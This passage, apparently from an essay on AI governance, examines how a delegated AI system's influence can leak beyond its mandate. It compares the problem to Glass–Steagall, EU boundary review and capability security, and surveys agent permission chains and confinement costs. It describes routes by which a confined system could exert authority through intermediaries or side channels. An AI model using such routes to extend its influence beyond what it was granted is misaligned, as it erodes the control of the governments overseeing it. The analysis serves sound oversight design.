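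The philosopher Tamar Sharon has used Walzer's theory to study technology companies that move into medicine. In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, Sharon (2021) argues that these companies also bring values other than those of the market, such as efficiency in handling data, which many doctors and researchers welcome. Sharon argues that critics miss these values when they describe the move, as they usually do, as the market invading health care. For example, a Dutch university hospital studied Parkinson's disease with Verily, a sister company of Google. According to the study plan, Verily's skill in analysis would help answer important clinical questions.

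In *Sphere transgressions*, Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) conclude that digital expertise has become a dominant good. Technology companies may have earned their lead in computing fairly, but it now gives them a say in what schools teach and how pupils learn. Schools and hospitals often want the companies' help, so Stevens and colleagues think the demand for it deserves as much scrutiny as the supply. A ban on buying influence would not stop companies from gaining it this way, because schools and hospitals invite them for their expertise.

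Privacy law doesn't stop a delegate from moving into other domains either. In 2020 Apple and Google built a privacy-friendly system for apps that warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19, and it gave the two companies a part in managing the epidemic. The British government wanted a different design, which would have sent records of contacts to a central database. But iPhones restricted how such apps could use Bluetooth, and in tests the British app detected only about 4 per cent of iPhones. In June 2020 the government switched to the companies' design.

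Many privacy experts preferred that design anyway. But phone makers with a different view could have made the British app work, so their control of phones decided a public health question. This is good evidence that authority in one domain can leak into another, in this case more because the app depended on the phone makers than because of their expertise.

Evidence from other sectors is thinner. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, Sharon's project tracked nine technology corporations as they entered education, law, agriculture and other fields. But a company can be present in a field without influencing its decisions. For example, a hospital may switch from one company's record software to another's and still treat patients exactly as before.

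Stevens and colleagues also concede that the digital may be a layer that runs through every sphere rather than a separate sphere. The same doubt applies to a general-purpose AI model. If its expertise belongs to no particular domain, there is no obvious place for a government to set the limit of the model's authority.

### Keeping two businesses apart

A stricter method is to forbid an organisation to work in both domains. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933. Four of its sections, known as the Glass–Steagall Act, barred banks that took deposits from underwriting or dealing in most shares and bonds, and barred firms in that business from taking deposits. J.P. Morgan & Co. chose to keep taking deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935.

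Congress feared that a bank would use its depositors' money to support the price of shares it was selling. It also feared that a bank that knew a borrower was in trouble would sell the borrower's bonds to the public and use the proceeds to recover its own loan. Separation blocked both the resource and information channels, so regulators did not have to judge each deal.

The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared bonds issued before 1933 in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) and found that those underwritten by banks' affiliates had defaulted less often than similar bonds from independent investment banks. By separating commercial from investment banking, Congress may have given up some useful knowledge of borrowers to prevent an abuse that was rarer than it thought.

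The law's weak point was that it did not define "engaged principally". It barred a bank from sharing an owner with a firm engaged principally in the forbidden securities business. In 1987 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, decided that a subsidiary was not "engaged principally" in that business if it earned no more than 5 per cent of its revenue there, and a federal appeals court upheld this reading the next year. The Federal Reserve raised the limit to 10 per cent in 1989 and to 25 per cent from 1997.

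Because the limit was a share of revenue, a bank could also raise the dollar amount it allowed by moving permitted business into the subsidiary. A subsidiary with $570 million of permitted revenue, from trading government bonds for example, could earn $30 million from forbidden business under the 5 per cent limit and $190 million under the 25 per cent limit. If the bank moved in business that brought another $570 million of permitted revenue, the subsidiary could earn $380 million from forbidden business under the 25 per cent limit.

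In 1998 Citicorp, a banking group, merged with Travelers, an insurer that also owned a large securities firm. The law gave the new group at least two years to sell whatever it was not allowed to own. It didn't have to sell its insurance business, because in November 1999 Congress removed the barriers to common ownership. The rules that stop a deposit-taking bank itself from dealing in most securities stayed in force.

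The Act kept the two businesses largely apart for about fifty years, which is a good record for a written limit. Regulators and legislators then loosened it openly, after years of well-funded lobbying by banks. People disagree about whether the change contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most prominent failures, were investment banks of the kind the Act had always permitted.

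A similar law for AI might bar the company that supplies the freight system from selling advice on trade or defence. This would go further than using separate AI systems for separate domains, since one company could supply all of those systems. But regulators would soon have to decide whether a forecast of port traffic counts as trade advice, and the law would not address dependence.

### Who rules on the boundary

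Somebody has to decide disputes over a delegate's limits. The European Union may act only where its treaties allow it. When national parliaments use the yellow card against a proposal, the European Commission, which made the proposal, rules on the objection. In 2012 the parliaments cast 19 of their 54 votes (two per country) against a proposal, and 18 were enough to force a review. Rost cites research showing that most of their objections were really about whether the proposal was a good one, not about who should decide.

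The Commission withdrew that proposal for other reasons. Parliaments triggered the procedure again in 2013, against a European public prosecutor, and in 2016, against new rules for workers sent abroad. The Commission kept both proposals and both became law, although the prosecutor's office covers only the countries that chose to join. The procedure takes little effort and lets parliaments object, but it has never forced the Commission to give way.

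An independent court can do more. The European Court of Justice, for example, annulled the Union's first ban on tobacco advertising. Courts are more hesitant when the dispute depends on the delegate's expertise. In 2015 the same court ruled that the European Central Bank's 2012 plan to buy the bonds of troubled governments counted as monetary policy, and it gave the Bank wide discretion because the choices were technical.

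Germany's Constitutional Court was less deferential. In May 2020 it ruled that the Bank had exceeded its powers in another bond-buying programme, because the Bank had not shown that it had weighed the economic side effects. The court gave it three months to show this. The Bank supplied documents, the German parliament found them sufficient, and the purchases continued.

A court also needs an act to rule on. The European court can annul only measures intended to have legal effects, and the Central Bank's 2011 letter to Berlusconi was formally just advice. Most leakage also occurs through advice with no formal legal effect. When the defence minister drops a plan because the freight system marked it as impractical, the minister has acted lawfully and the system has made no decision that a court could annul.

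### A remedy for each way a mandate grows

Rost proposes a remedy for each of the three ways a capable system's mandate could grow. A constitution that is hard to amend would stop legislatures from handing the system one domain after another because it performs well. Rules agreed beforehand would govern what it may do in a crisis. An independent body would settle disputes about unclear boundaries. Rost classes the problem as "design-tractable", meaning that better institutions might solve it without new political theory.

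A mandate that is hard to change may also be hard to reduce. A government could avoid this by requiring a two-thirds vote to widen the mandate and a simple majority to narrow it. The two-thirds requirement would delay or block some extensions that would have helped.

The freight law might provide for crises by letting the system requisition private lorries during a flood. This power would lapse after 14 days unless parliament renewed it, much as a Roman dictator's command ended after six months. Someone other than the system would have to declare the emergency, because otherwise the system could extend its own powers by predicting a flood. In Somalia, rules written in advance might have given the Security Council an option between doing nothing and hunting for Aidid, but such rules can't cover a crisis that nobody has imagined.

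All three remedies deal with mandate growth, and none would stop ministers from arranging their plans around the system.

### What a list of permissions misses

Computer scientists encountered a similar gap between formal rights and actual influence when they tried to protect files from untrustworthy programs. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) calls what a program may do directly its "permission", and everything it can bring about, directly or through others, its "authority". Authority in this sense is a kind of power, not a recognised right to decide. In Miller's example, Bob lacks permission to write to a password file, but he may talk to Alice, who has it. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file through her.

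A government could be in the same position with a research system and a fertiliser factory. The research system is only allowed to write reports. The factory's control program reads the reports and sets the temperature of the reactor. If the control program adopts whatever temperature the latest report recommends, the research system controls the reactor's temperature.

A government that wants to know whether this arrangement is safe could check it in three ways:

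| What the government checks | What it finds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The list of permissions | The research system has no permission to touch the reactor | Misses everything done through the controller |
| The map of who can reach whom | The research system might be able to do anything the controller can | Raises an alarm about many harmless arrangements |
| The map, plus the controller's behaviour | The controller ignores any report outside 440 to 460 degrees, so the research system can vary the temperature by 20 degrees | Requires reliable knowledge of how the controller behaves |

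Miller prefers the third kind of check. The first is unsafe because an arrangement can pass it and still let a program reach what it shouldn't. The second catches every effect that travels along the permitted routes, but it requires assuming the worst of everyone on the way. If 40 government offices were connected by chains of reports, the result would be that each might control the other 39. Predicting exactly what will happen is not feasible, because it depends on everything that every program will do. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas.

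The third check is much harder if the controller is a minister, because no engineer can read a minister's behaviour from a program. It is also hard if the controller is an AI agent, which decides what to do as it goes along. The government could put a short, fixed program between the agent and the reactor to reject any temperature outside the range. This would protect the reactor, but ministries rarely make decisions that can be reduced to a range of numbers.

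Miller's analysis leaves out covert and side channels, through which programs affect one another outside the official routes. It would miss much leakage for a similar reason. A trade minister could change a quota for fear of late trains without ever receiving a message about quotas from the freight system.

### Passing on less than one holds

AI agents increasingly delegate parts of their work to other agents, which makes these chains longer. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that permissions shrink at every step. If the freight system asks another agent why a train is late, it should pass on only the right to read that train's records, not its access to the signals. A fault or an attack at the end of the chain can then do little damage. In high-stakes fields such as health care, they would grant access only while a task lasts, and sometimes only after a person has approved it.

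Since agents invent new ways of doing things, nobody can list every action they may take. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) therefore suggests limiting what an agent can work on, for instance by letting it "edit proposals but not budgets". This rule is clear enough for a computer to enforce, but it is less effective at confining influence, because an agent that edits every proposal can do much to determine what the budget has to pay for.

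*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping two maps. One records who gave which rights to whom, and those rights should only narrow. The other records where information came from and where it can go. Before each tool use, a check should consult both maps to determine whether the agent has the right to act and whether the information behind the action is allowed to trigger it. For example, the factory controller may have the right to shut down the reactor, but a research report should not be enough to make it do so.

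Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems: enforcing such checks while agents are working, and limiting what many separately permitted actions add up to. An agent that may look up one shipment at a time reveals little with each search, but a million searches would reproduce the country's trade records.

These principles could restrict the resource and information channels between computer systems more precisely than the legal methods can, but they don't affect dependence.

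### What confinement costs

The main objection to confinement is that a boundary tight enough to stop leakage may also stop whatever made delegation worthwhile. A government could prevent a research system from influencing anyone by letting nobody read its reports, but then it couldn't use the research. The objection matters most in domains such as research and forecasting, where the results are valuable only if other people use them. A museum, by contrast, could seal off a system that catalogues its beetles and lose almost nothing.

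One reply is that most systems have far more access than they need. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) compares two commands that copy a file on a Unix computer. "cp" receives the names of two files and has to find the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. "cat" can receive the two files already opened, and could do the same job with access to nothing else. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) argues that programmers could have both security and functionality if they granted only the access each task requires.

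The freight system probably has surplus access too. To move tanks, it needs to know their weight and the date, but not what the exercise is for. The army could withhold the exercise plan without delaying any trains. Once the government has removed all the surplus access, though, any further restriction will make the system worse at its job.

The replacement test suggests another reply. Most of the benefit of delegating freight comes from things any competent system would do, whereas leakage consists of effects that depend on which system the government chose. So a government can limit the system's discretion over choices that matter little to the domain. If four repair dates are equally good for freight, the system can list all four and the army can pick one. Norway's oil fund does something similar by following an index, which removes most of the manager's discretion and costs little in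 returns.

But the government has to verify that the four dates are equal, which takes inspectors who can judge the system's work. If one date is €2 million better than the others, a neutral choice can forgo that money. This reply helps little when the options differ greatly and only the system can compare them, as with two untested ways of storing electricity.

A government can also pay to keep an AI within one domain. Suppose an AI freight system saves €100 million a year compared with human dispatchers. A reserve crew costs €25 million, inspectors cost €10 million, and hiding who owns the containers costs €15 million in lost efficiency. The government still gains €50 million. If the system saved only €30 million, the same limits would cost more than it saved, and the human dispatchers should keep the job. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that negotiating and checking the delegation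 of a small task can cost more than the task is worth.

The costs in this sum appear in the budget every year, but the benefit, influence that didn't spread beyond the railway, doesn't appear anywhere. After ten years without a stoppage, a finance minister will be tempted to cut a crew that has never had to run the railway. If the crew ran the trains for one day each year, parliament would have some evidence of what it is paying for, though the trains would be slower that day.
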